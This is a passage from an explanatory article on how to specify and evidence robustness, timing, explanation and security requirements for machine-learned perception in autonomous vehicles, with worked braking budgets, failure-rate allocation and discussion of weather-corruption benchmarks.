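# Assurance requirements for machine-learning components of autonomous systems

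## What it means to assure a learned component

Autonomous vehicles, drones and robots act in the physical world with little or no human help. Most of them rely on machine learning, because nobody knows how to write rules by hand for recognising a person in a video image. Engineers instead train a program on many labelled examples. *Assurance* is the work of justifying trust in the resulting system by stating what it will do and gathering evidence that it will do it. Assurance is an established discipline for conventional software, but much of it does not carry over to software whose behaviour comes from data.

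People who must rely on a learned component tend to want four things from it. It should tolerate natural or malicious noise in its input. It should come with explanations that a person can obtain and check. It should answer before a deadline, even on a busy processor or a poor network. Its accuracy and speed should be guaranteed, usually probabilistically, against an attacker of stated strength.

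### A detector in a pipeline

An autonomous vehicle on a city street might have a camera that delivers ten images a second. An object detector, which is a neural network, turns each image into a list of boxes with labels such as "pedestrian". A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next, a planner chooses a speed and a course, and a controller converts these into brake pressure and steering angle. In this system, only the detector is a *learned component*, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. *Assured Autonomy*, from the US military research funding agency DARPA, uses a somewhat wider definition that also covers components that go on learning while they operate.

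If a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the detector returns an empty list, the planner holds the vehicle's speed, as it should on an empty road. The vehicle hits the pedestrian even though every stage after the detector works as its programmers intended.

Reviewing the detector's code would not have revealed the problem. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the detector's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights set during training. A reviewer can confirm that every multiplication is correct and still not know how the detector handles people in dark coats. In conventional safety-critical software, engineers also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Nobody can do this for "detect pedestrians", because there is no definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels and no identifiable group of weights that implements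 one. The training images serve as the specification instead, so any cases they omit are missing from it.

Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Grand Challenges in Resilience*, give much the same diagnosis and add that learned models are highly non-linear, so many of the tools for analysing ordinary programs do not work on them. They cite a crash, with no attacker involved, in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a trailer because the system failed to recognise the white vehicle against a bright sky.

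A partial specification can require, for instance, that a slight change in lighting not change an image's label, and developers can test for violations without defining a pedestrian. Bagchi and colleagues report using tools of this kind to find thousands of errors in image classifiers, object detectors and self-driving software. But a detector that never reports a pedestrian would pass the lighting test. The researchers' verification tools also check properties only around a limited set of sample images, and they concede that they only hope the properties will hold for unseen images.

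### Assurance is relative to a setting

Engineers usually present the case for a system as an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about the system holds in a stated setting. Much of that setting is the *operating domain*, which is the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system is meant to work. An argument that holds for dry suburban streets may not hold for a snowy motorway. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a US workshop series, states that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the assumptions behind the reasoning and the faults and threats considered. The report also names the lack of unambiguous requirements as a significant bottleneck for verification.

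Threats need the same care as weather. No component can withstand an opponent who can do anything, such as unplug the camera. A claim about security therefore has to name a *bounded adversary*, an attacker whose powers are limited in a stated way. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, work with an attacker who prints a pattern and sticks it somewhere in the scene. Let x be an image, y its correct label, M the model, and A(x) the set of all images that the attacker can make from x by filling one region of limited size with any pixels at all. The model is certifiably robust at x if someone can prove that

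M(x′) = M(x) = y for every x′ in A(x).

The proof covers every attack in A(x), including those that use methods nobody has invented yet or come from attackers who know the defence in full detail, but it covers nothing outside that set. In the main experiments, A(x) is limited to one square patch that covers 2% of the image's pixels and can be anywhere in the image, so the proof does not cover a second patch or fog.

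### The parts of a complete requirement

"The detector is robust" is not yet a requirement, because no test result could contradict it. A version that somebody could check might read as follows (the figures are only for illustration):

> The detector reports a pedestrian within 100 milliseconds of the first image that shows the person within 30 metres, in at least 99.9% of encounters drawn at random from the vehicle's approved city routes. This claim applies in daylight, at up to 36 km/h, with the mapping and logging programs running on the same processor. It also applies when an attacker places one printed patch covering up to 2% of the image, provided the attacker cannot choose the encounter or touch the vehicle's computers. The developer supports the claim at 95% confidence with 2,995 independently drawn encounters, all successful. For each encounter, the developer provides a proof that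 no permitted patch hides the pedestrian and a log of the response time.

| Part | Words that fill it | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | reports the pedestrian, on time | whether "robust" means correct, prompt or merely unchanged |
| Conditions | approved routes, daylight, up to 36 km/h, two other programs running | whether the claim applies at night, or on a busier processor |
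| Adversary | one patch of up to 2%, no choice of encounter, no access to the computers | which attacks would refute the claim |
| Numerical bound | 100 milliseconds, 30 metres | how late is too late |
| Probability, and what it is taken over | 99.9% of encounters drawn at random from the routes | what the percentage is a percentage of |
| Evidence | 2,995 encounters with proofs and logs, at 95% confidence | why anyone should believe the figure |

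The number of encounters is 2,995 because, if the true success rate were below 99.9%, the chance of that many successes in a row would be less than 0.999 to the power 2,995, which is just under 5%. After a single failure, the developer would have to collect more encounters.

The probability is the part of an assurance claim that people most often leave incomplete. If a detector processes ten images a second and meets its deadline on 99% of them, it is late on 360 of the 36,000 images it processes each hour. If the late images are scattered, the vehicle occasionally loses a tenth of a second and recovers with the next image. If they are consecutive, because another program has taken over the processor, the vehicle has no timely detections for 36 seconds. The percentage is the same in both cases. For pedestrian detection, it is more useful to measure the probability of failure per encounter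 than per image.

Assurance is harder when an attacker can choose when to act. Xiang and colleagues report certified robust accuracy, the fraction of test images for which the proof succeeds. For each of those images the guarantee covers every permitted patch, but the fraction is an average over the test set. It does not limit the success rate of an attacker who can wait for a scene where the proof fails. The sample requirement therefore has to stipulate that the attacker cannot choose the encounter, and a developer who cannot defend that assumption should not quote the 99.9%.

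### Where the four requirements come from

The habit of asking for all four together owes a good deal to US research with defence money behind it. One starting point was civilian. In March 2019 the National Science Foundation sponsored a workshop on resilience at Purdue University in Indiana, and the paper by Bagchi and colleagues came out of it. They sort what can go wrong, which they call perturbations, into three kinds:

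- natural failures of hardware or software, including programs that compete for a shared resource;
- failures that an attacker induces;
- unexpected inputs from the physical world and from people.

For the street vehicle, these perturbations might be an overloaded processor, a printed patch, and a pedestrian in a carnival costume. A system that cannot handle a perturbation may fail hard, such as when the software crashes, or soft, such as when it misses a deadline. A correct answer that comes too late therefore counts as a failure. According to the paper, formal specifications often leave out timing, and no amount of verification can make up for the omission. It suggests specifying time limits, for example a maximum of 10 milliseconds for a driver-assistance system to recognise an object. It also predicts that guarantees for programs that trade some accuracy for speed will be probabilistic.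 It rated none of the solutions it surveyed as mature.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme approached the problem through safety engineering. According to DARPA, existing safety standards mainly suit systems with a human in the loop, and current methods assume that a system stops learning once it is in use. The programme proposed "continual assurance", in which engineers provisionally establish safety and correct function at design time, then monitor and update that judgment during operation as the system and its surroundings change. It aimed to produce a set of public tools for designers. The research institute SRI received about $2 million for its part, according to its *ALES in Assured Autonomy*. Purdue was one of four university partners of the software company Galois in a project under the programme, described in Galois' *Assured Learning*.

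The closest predecessor of the full set is SCRAMBLE, a project on autonomous military operations that the Army Research Laboratory funded at Purdue and Princeton from August 2020 to 2025. *Team of 5 awarded grant to collaborate with Army Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Satterfield, 2020) reports that the award was worth $3.7 million, within a $72 million Army programme. In the public abstract of their proposal, *SCRAMBLE*, Bagchi, Chaterji and colleagues promise algorithms with "probabilistic guarantees on security and latency" under "rigorously quantified adversary models". They contrast this with devising a separate fix for each known attack.

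The abstract also distinguishes two places where an opponent can interfere. In an adversarial *control plane*, some of the machines that run the algorithms are compromised and may leak information or return false results. For example, a roadside computer might report to the vehicle that an occupied crossing is empty. In an adversarial *data plane*, the machines are not compromised, but the data are incomplete, uncertain or manipulated, for example by a patch on the pedestrian's jacket. The distinction matters for assurance because a proof about image patches assumes that the computer running the detector is not compromised.

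Purdue University's *Research to bring more secure software for autonomous battlefield operations* (2020) describes three strands of research. Prateek Mittal of Princeton led the work on algorithms that withstand manipulated data, David Inouye on interpretable algorithms, and Saurabh Bagchi and Mung Chiang on secure execution across many machines. According to the announcement, the work on interpretable algorithms aims to increase a soldier's trust in the machine. That goal is doubtful on its own, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer also increases trust. Inouye describes a better goal, that explaining a change in the operating environment should help people decide whether to trust the system or investigate a component that may be compromised.

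### What SCRAMBLE delivered

The public record contains research papers and a description of work in progress. The project's own page, Purdue University's *Assured Autonomy Innovation Institute*, lists five representative publications from 2020 and 2021. They cover limits on how well any classifier can perform against an attacker, a network with built-in explanations, a method for identifying which inputs have shifted, the freshness of information sent over shared channels, and object detection on mobile devices that adapts to the video and the processor's load.

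Three years into the project, Bagchi and two Army scientists gave a fuller account in Purdue University's *Assured autonomy* (2023). The article describes work on secure mission planning, on learning that tolerates poisoned data or models, and on privacy when many devices train a model together. It also states that their compressed models for streaming video and audio can still provide probabilistic guarantees on accuracy and latency. This claim comes closest to the original promise, but the article gives no figures or conditions for it and specifies no adversary, so on its own the claim fills only the first row of the table above. The article acknowledges that guarantees for components did not yet combine into guarantees for whole systems, and that the field still needed guarantees under "uncertain failures and unknown attacks". Unknown methods of attack are manageable, as the patch proofs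 show, but only if someone has bounded the attacker's powers beforehand.

The Army planned to evaluate the prototype on its own test bed, and *Announcement of Graduate Research Assistantship Positions on a 5-Year Assured Autonomy Project* (Bagchi, 2021) mentions a second one at Purdue with fixed nodes and drones. Neither the project's page nor the 2023 article reports results from either test bed. The group kept publishing on related subjects. Its list of papers, Purdue University's *Distributed Secure Systems* (2020, since extended to 2025), includes a defence against poisoned models and several new attacks on shared training, but it has no funding labels to show which papers belong to SCRAMBLE. Bagchi now directs CHORUS, a centre for resilient transport systems funded by the National Science Foundation. Purdue University's *Purdue-led CHORUS center showcases advances in safer autonomous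 transportation* (2026) reports that the centre's researchers have tried their security defences on a 2025 Hyundai Palisade.

A related method shows what a measurable requirement for explanations could look like. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022), whose code Inouye's laboratory hosts, describes how to explain to an operator how new data differ from old. The operator chooses how many features the explanation may mention and sees a score for how much of the difference it accounts for. In a comparison of online comments about women with comments about men, the best single word accounted for 6.9% of the difference and ten words for 16.8%. The score measures how well the explanation fits the data, not whether the operator understands it or draws the right conclusion from it, which the paper leaves to the operator.

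### Why the requirements interact

The four requirements are hard to meet separately because they draw on the same computer. Xiang and colleagues found that many certified defences against patches need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model. One leading defence masks different parts of the image in turn and runs the whole model on each masked copy, so that at least one copy hides the patch. If the plain detector took 30 milliseconds, a defence needing 10 to 100 times the computation would take between 0.3 and 3 seconds. The vehicle in the sample requirement moves at 10 metres a second, so it would cover the entire 30 metres in the 3 seconds before the slowest defence produced an answer. Even a defence that took 0.3 seconds would miss its deadline on every image.

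Some defences need less computation but are less accurate. One early design lets each internal feature see only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features and the model needs to run only once. Its accuracy on unattacked images was 54.6%, where standard models exceed 80%. *PatchCURE* combines this approach with repeated runs, running the early layers once and repeating only the later ones. Moving the dividing line between them can make the model faster but less robust. The fastest versions run about as fast as an undefended model and beat earlier fast defences by more than 18 percentage points of certified accuracy. Of the earlier slow defences, only the one that masks the image and reruns the whole model remains more robust. These results are for image classification, a simpler task than finding pedestrians. They also measure speed as average images per second,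 which does not show whether the slowest image meets a deadline.

Explanations also take processor time. A common way to explain a detection is to hide parts of the image one after another and watch how the output changes. With 100 such trials at 30 milliseconds each, one explanation takes three seconds of processor time. If the detector shares that processor, either the explanation waits or the detector runs late, and operators are most likely to ask for an explanation when something odd is happening on the road. A second processor would relieve the conflict but add expense, weight and power consumption, which are hard to accept on the cheap embedded devices that *Research Challenges for Combined Autonomy, AI, and Real-Time Assurance*, by Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, addresses. Evidence for each requirement therefore has to come from the configuration that will run in operation, with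 the defence switched on and the explanation program loaded.

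## Turning a system hazard into component requirements

The 100 milliseconds and 99.9% in the sample requirement were illustrations. To justify real figures, engineers first identify a hazard, a way the vehicle could cause harm. They then state a *safety goal* that rules it out, decide how much of that goal depends on the detector, and express the detector's part as something a test can measure. Road-vehicle standards and several research guides describe this process but leave the final numbers to the developer.

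### Hazards without a fault

For road vehicles, engineers usually start with ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard, which covers malfunctions of hardware and software. They grade each hazardous event by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people can still prevent the harm. A table converts the three grades into an integrity level from A (lowest) to D, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

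A detector can miss a person in a dark coat even when its chips and code work as designed, so the miss is not a malfunction in this sense. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards, which come from performance limits or from misuse that the developer could have foreseen.

The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same event. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) considers a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers the feature there. Under ISO 26262, the event is rated QM, and the analysis sets no safety requirement because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk for any event that could injure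 someone and that people cannot generally control. That assessment can produce new requirements for the perception software.

The developer must decide and defend how much risk may remain. One common principle is a *positive risk balance*, which requires that switching the system on reduce the average risk compared with human driving. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, use it in their account of how BMW developed its first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Their examples, which use illustrative figures, include three responses to a hazard. They accept the risk of a tree falling in front of the car because it would cause about six severe injuries in ten billion hours. They drop automatic lane changes from the product because the planned sensors could not make them safe enough. They require the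 system to avoid colliding with a stopped vehicle that blocks part of the lane.

### From a safety goal to nine frames

For the street vehicle, the hazard is that it fails to brake for a person in its path. The safety goal is that it stops in time for any pedestrian who first becomes visible at a distance of 20 metres or more. It travels at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) on a dry road and can slow down by 5 m/s². The 20 metres then divide as follows:

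| Use | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Braking to a stop | 10² ÷ (2 × 5) | 10 m |
| Delay before the brakes act | 0.3 s at 10 m/s | 3 m |
| Margin in front of the pedestrian | chosen by the developer | 4 m |
| Left for detection | 20 − 10 − 3 − 4 | 3 m |

The vehicle covers those last 3 metres in 0.3 seconds. A camera that delivers 30 images, or *frames*, a second takes nine in that time. The camera described earlier, at ten images a second, would take only three, so the example uses the faster camera from here on. The requirement for the detector becomes:

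> In each encounter, at least three of the detector's first nine outputs are timely and correct.

An output is *timely* here if it arrives before the next frame, about 33 milliseconds later, and *correct* if it places a box on the pedestrian. Requiring three detections before braking is a compromise. If the vehicle braked after one, every false detection would cause an emergency stop in traffic. If it waited for nine, a single missed frame would be enough to violate the safety goal.

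The number of frames available, nine in this case, depends heavily on the rest of the vehicle. At 11 metres a second, braking takes 12.1 metres and the delay takes another 3.3 metres, which leaves 0.6 metres and time for only one frame. A wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s² has almost the same effect at the original speed. In either case, no improvement to the detector could produce three outputs in time, so the developer would have to lower the speed or accept a smaller margin. The safety goal does not cover a child who runs out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead, because braking and delay alone take 13 metres. That is a separate hazard, and the remedy is to drive more slowly past parked vans.

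### AMLAS and the origin of a figure

The best-known public method for deriving component requirements from system hazards is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) assumes that safety engineers have already written requirements for the whole system, including the acceptable level of risk. Engineers then give the component a requirement that does not refer to machine learning, taking into account any other sensor or person that could catch its errors. For example, a vehicle's pedestrian detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the vehicle is 50 metres away. Engineers next translate this requirement into measurable properties of the model, such as detecting a person's presence with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose. They use expert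 judgement or simulation to check that a component with these properties would make the system safe. Later stages cover the data, training, verification and integration.

AMLAS always requires targets for performance and for robustness, meaning performance on inputs that are similar but not identical to the training data. The developer has to list the relevant variations, such as flooded roads or a failing sensor. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a mathematical guarantee about small pixel changes in one image is little evidence that the component can handle rain. They also call for timing tests on the integrated component, because response times depend on the hardware. Requirements for interpretability or security belong in the safety case only if they affect safety. In the pedestrian example, nobody could read an explanation in 0.3 seconds, so explanations could help only people with more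 time, such as an engineer investigating a missed pedestrian.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to a complete example and published everything. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian. Their hazard analysis found two dangers. The system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for a "ghost", which they judged much harder for the driver to counteract. From these they arrived at several numerical requirements, among them:

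- an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres;
- at most 0.1% false detections per image;
- no pedestrian missed in more than one of five consecutive frames, in 99% of such sequences;
- a speed of at least ten frames a second.

Some of these figures are better supported than others. The detector has to work once a collision is less than four seconds away, a threshold the researchers checked against braking distances. They took the 93% from the example in AMLAS and then confirmed that SMIRK could achieve it, which does not show that the risk at 93% is acceptable. The 93% requirement is also weaker than the requirement on sequences. If a detector finds the pedestrian in 93% of frames and its misses are independent, it meets the one-in-five limit in about 96% of sequences, not the required 99%.

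SMIRK has no security requirements because ISO 21448 explicitly excludes deliberate attacks. A developer who expects someone to wear a printed patch to evade detection has to take a requirement covering a bounded adversary from another source. SMIRK's models also do not explain their outputs.

### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. Developers derive requirements from the component's function, the safety requirements allocated to it, its possible inputs, a set of desirable properties, a safety analysis, and weaknesses they find in operation. Abbaspour and colleagues follow these steps for the software that decides whether the car is on the motorway. For robustness, they require that its accuracy fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres, the camera image is noisy, or there is light to moderate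 rain. For timing, the software must compute a confidence score at least five times a second and request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if the score falls below 0.80. They derive no requirement for explanations.

The example is a proof of concept, and it shows how easily plausible figures can conflict. One specification requires at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The module produces five scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time. A developer could therefore report success on accuracy while badly exceeding the limit on false classifications.

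Abbaspour and colleagues propose using test results to correct such choices. The developer measures the remaining risk in tests and compares it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the developer tightens the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. The initial guesses then matter less, but the procedure needs a defensible target and enough test data.

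The specification leaves other matters open too. Werling and colleagues note that it recommends the same methods for every integrity level. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a study of large language models in vehicles, concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models. The study focuses on two problems, one of which is latency.

### Aviation guidance

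The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not fully autonomous ones. It adds "learning assurance", a set of objectives for data, training and verification, to the usual development process. It covers explanations more fully than AMLAS does, with objectives for what users need to understand and when. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on more formal guidance. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been drafting a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for developing aircraft systems with machine learning.

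Aviation also has an example of a requirement precise enough to prove. Hawkins and colleagues cite a neural network for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to steer away from other aircraft. Researchers used automated theorem-proving tools to check that the network's alerts were consistent across regions of the input space. They could do this because the inputs are a few quantities with a physical meaning, unlike the pixels of a camera image.

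### Duties under EU and Chinese law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical thresholds. Providers must declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use and take measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. The article does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. The Act exempts systems used solely for military purposes.

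These duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament approved changes to the AI Act in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The remaining high-risk deadline is in August 2028.

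China has a binding standard for automated driving that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, excluding automated parking. At Level 3, a driver must be ready to take over on request, and the vehicle must monitor whether the driver is ready. At Level 4, the system does not rely on a driver within its operating domain. Manufacturers must run simulations, track tests and road tests, and maintain safety assurance throughout the product's life.

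Chinese and US experts jointly lead a separate international project to define numerical indicators for AI safety in vehicles. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report by the broadcaster CRI, quotes Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, who cites a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving. Li says developers must then divide this limit among AI subsystems in different scenarios.

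### Dividing a failure rate

Whether Li's limit of one failure per 10,000 hours is acceptable depends on what counts as a failure. Werling and colleagues use an illustrative rate of 1.5 severe or fatal injuries per ten million hours of human driving. Li's limit is more than 600 times that rate, so it would be unacceptable if every failure caused such an injury. The failures it counts must therefore include many that hurt nobody, and each subsystem's share of the limit depends on how often that subsystem's failures hurt someone.

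For hazards that arise in short encounters, Werling and colleagues calculate the injury rate as

injury rate = encounters per hour × P(system fails) × P(collision) × P(injury),

where each probability assumes the event before it. In their example of the partly blocked lane, the car meets the obstruction once in 50 hours, a failure always causes a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the developer allows one death in a billion hours from this hazard, the system may fail in only one encounter in two million. Demonstrating that directly would take about two million encounters without a failure.

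The encounter rate matters just as much for detecting pedestrians. Suppose the developer allots a tenth of Li's limit, or one failure per 100,000 hours, to missed pedestrians. If someone steps into the vehicle's path once every ten hours, the vehicle may miss at most one person in 10,000. On a busier street, with one such encounter an hour, it may miss at most one in 100,000. The 99.9% in the earlier sample requirement would allow one miss per 1,000 hours on that street, ten times Li's limit for the entire vehicle.

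The vehicle's failure rate is also not the sum of its parts' failure rates. A tracker can bridge a few missed frames, so some of the detector's errors have no effect on the vehicle. Redundant sensors help much more, provided they fail independently. Werling and colleagues consider a car that brakes if any two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated failure rate for the car is about one in 90,000 encounters. If the second sensor's failures always coincided with the third's, the same data would give about one in 500. Heavy spray, or an overloaded processor that delays both sensors' results, could make them fail together.

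Existing standards do not settle how to divide a vehicle-level target among components. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 suggests this division but is vague about how to do it, while ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already done it.

### The case for and against numerical targets

Werling and colleagues argue that even approximate numbers lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative judgments. Numbers also suit perception better than the older rule that developers must fix every error they find, because no detector will ever be free of errors. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the British transport technology association ITS UK supports the government's draft safety principles but also calls for objective metrics and practical evidence requirements to go with them.

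The main objection to a numerical target is that it can be too small to test and too uncertain to defend. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software has no broadly accepted statistical method for validating reliability, which is why standards prescribe development practices instead. A single figure can also hide the errors that matter. Hawkins and colleagues note that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30, although both count as one error. A figure that suits one domain may also be wrong in another, so the Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022) uses words such as "appropriate" in its guidance and expects developers to justify their interpretation. This is flexible, but it lets developers choose a standard that their product already meets.

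A numerical requirement is easier to defend when others can challenge how it was derived. The safety-argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Britain's defence laboratory require a developer to show that requirements are well-defined, complete and valid, and to record reasons for doubting each claim. For the street vehicle, anyone can check the nine frames against speed, braking and visibility. The permitted failure probability is much less certain, because it depends on estimates of how often people step out and how often a miss leads to injury. The developer should state those estimates alongside the target, and revise the target when road data contradict the estimates.

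## Testing tolerance of natural and malicious noise

Rain on the lens and a printed patch on a jacket can both make a pedestrian detector miss someone, but they call for different tests. Rain occurs naturally on the vehicle's routes with some frequency, so engineers can sample rainy encounters and estimate how often the detector fails in them. An attacker picks a patch that works, so how often a random pattern would fool the detector matters very little.

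To put this precisely, let fail(x, t) be 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian in scene x after a change t to the input, and 0 if it does not. Engineers need to measure

- for natural noise, the average of fail(x, t) over the scenes and changes that occur in use;
- for malicious noise, the average over scenes of the maximum of fail(x, t) over every change t that the attacker's budget allows.

Suppose one printable pattern in a billion hides the pedestrian from the detector in every scene. The detector would then fail on average once in a billion encounters with random patterns, but an attacker who has found the pattern could make it fail every time.

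### How corruption benchmarks work

Labelled recordings of real bad weather are scarce and expensive, so researchers mostly simulate it. A *corruption benchmark* takes labelled images captured in good conditions and uses software to add simulated fog, blur, glare or sensor noise at several strengths. The labels stay valid because the objects have not moved. Researchers usually train the detector only on the clean images, so its score on the corrupted copies measures how well it performs in conditions absent from its training data.

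Research on driving mostly uses two benchmarks, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. They are corrupted versions of KITTI and nuScenes, which are collections of recordings from cars with cameras and LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances as a cloud of points. KITTI-C has 27 types of corruption at five levels of severity, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025).

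Real weather affects several sensors at once, so a good simulation must too. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates fog that blurs the camera image and removes LiDAR points depending on their distance. Simulated snow adds false LiDAR points. Simulated night changes only the camera image, because LiDAR supplies its own light. The tests also include sensor faults, such as a blank camera or a LiDAR that has lost some of its beams.

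The basic score for object detectors is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with missed objects and false detections. The mean AP over object classes or difficulty levels is called mAP. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector that scored 74.9 mAP on clean nuScenes data and 68.5 on average over 20 types of corruption. Its relative corruption error, the share of the clean score lost, was 8.55%. Another detector, RoboFusion, has almost the same relative error, 8.58%, but its score under corruption is 4.6 points lower.

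A relative score can make a poor detector look robust because its score has less room to fall. The survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists two more measures: the share of the clean score that a model retains, and a comparison with a fixed reference detector. The absolute score matters most for a safety argument, since a detector that is equally bad in all weather still puts pedestrians at risk.

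An average over types of corruption can hide large differences in performance. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) compares detectors on nuScenes-C. The weakest scored 41.68 in strong sunlight but 5.73 in snow, and its average over four kinds of weather, about 26, is far from both scores. The best detectors scored between 67 and 69 in all four.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) avoids the problem by scoring each model on its worst corruption. All 61 object detectors in the study did very badly on this measure because they failed almost completely on a few corruptions, including some kinds of motion blur and fog. Their scores dropped under most other corruptions but remained reasonable. The study keeps the most damaging corruptions in the score on the grounds that they are realistic.

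Training on corrupted data usually helps, though not for every object. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a method for making LiDAR detectors more robust, using corruption of severity four out of five. For cars on KITTI, the method raised AP from 61.03 to 64.35 with one detector and from 62.17 to 67.10 with another. Across two datasets, it improved AP for 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, detector and object class. The exception was a pedestrian detector, whose AP fell from 4.19 to 3.87. That detector was useless both before and after, which a developer would have hidden by reporting only the average gain.

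### Simulated and real weather

A benchmark that simulates weather is useful as evidence only if the simulated weather affects the model as real weather does. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked this for segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They took models trained on clear street scenes and scored them on both software-made corruptions of such scenes and real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

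| Software-made corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 types | All real conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial snow worked well although it does not look like real snow. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. How realistic a simulation looks is evidently a poor guide to whether it is good enough.

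Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the synthetic tests are a reliable proxy overall. The correlation supports this only for choosing between models, because it could be perfect even if every model scored 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow. To state a failure rate for the street vehicle, the developer needs real recordings from its routes, at least for fog and darkness.

### Weighting failures by how often conditions occur

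Benchmarks give each type of corruption the same weight, but some types occur more often than others in a city. The *operational profile* of a system is the distribution of inputs it meets in use. The next table applies an invented profile to the street vehicle.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Misses per 10,000 encounters in that condition | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
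| Dry, good light | 80% | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rain | 15% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Low sun | 4% | 10 | 0.40 |
| Fog | 1% | 200 | 2.00 |
| All | 100% | | 3.95 |

The vehicle misses about four pedestrians in 10,000 encounters. Weighting all conditions equally, rather than by how often they occur, would have given 54. Fog is present in 1% of encounters but accounts for half the misses, so excluding it from the operating domain would halve the rate. In a coastal city with fog in 5% of encounters and correspondingly fewer dry ones, the same vehicle would miss about 12 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters.

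Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same weighted sum to much smaller regions of the input space. They divide the space into m cells and compute

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. They first make the cells so small that each should contain only one true class. They estimate each Opᵢ from operating data and each λᵢ by trying random inputs within the cell. Finally they add up the products and carry the uncertainty of the estimates through to the total.

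In a small example with two-dimensional points and 62,500 cells, the unweighted average of the λᵢ was 0.30% and the weighted rate was 0.49%. The weighted rate was higher because the errors lay near the border between the classes, as did many of the inputs. Images have far too many possible cells to evaluate them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile in that compressed form, and test only a sample of cells.

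The method depends on assumptions that a reviewer should question. It assumes that the data reflect actual use, but developers commonly balance training data between classes, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Where a cell contains no labelled example, as most don't, the method takes the model's own majority answer as the truth, so a model that is consistently wrong throughout the cell counts as right. A model could easily be wrong in this way about the pedestrian in a carnival costume.

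### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

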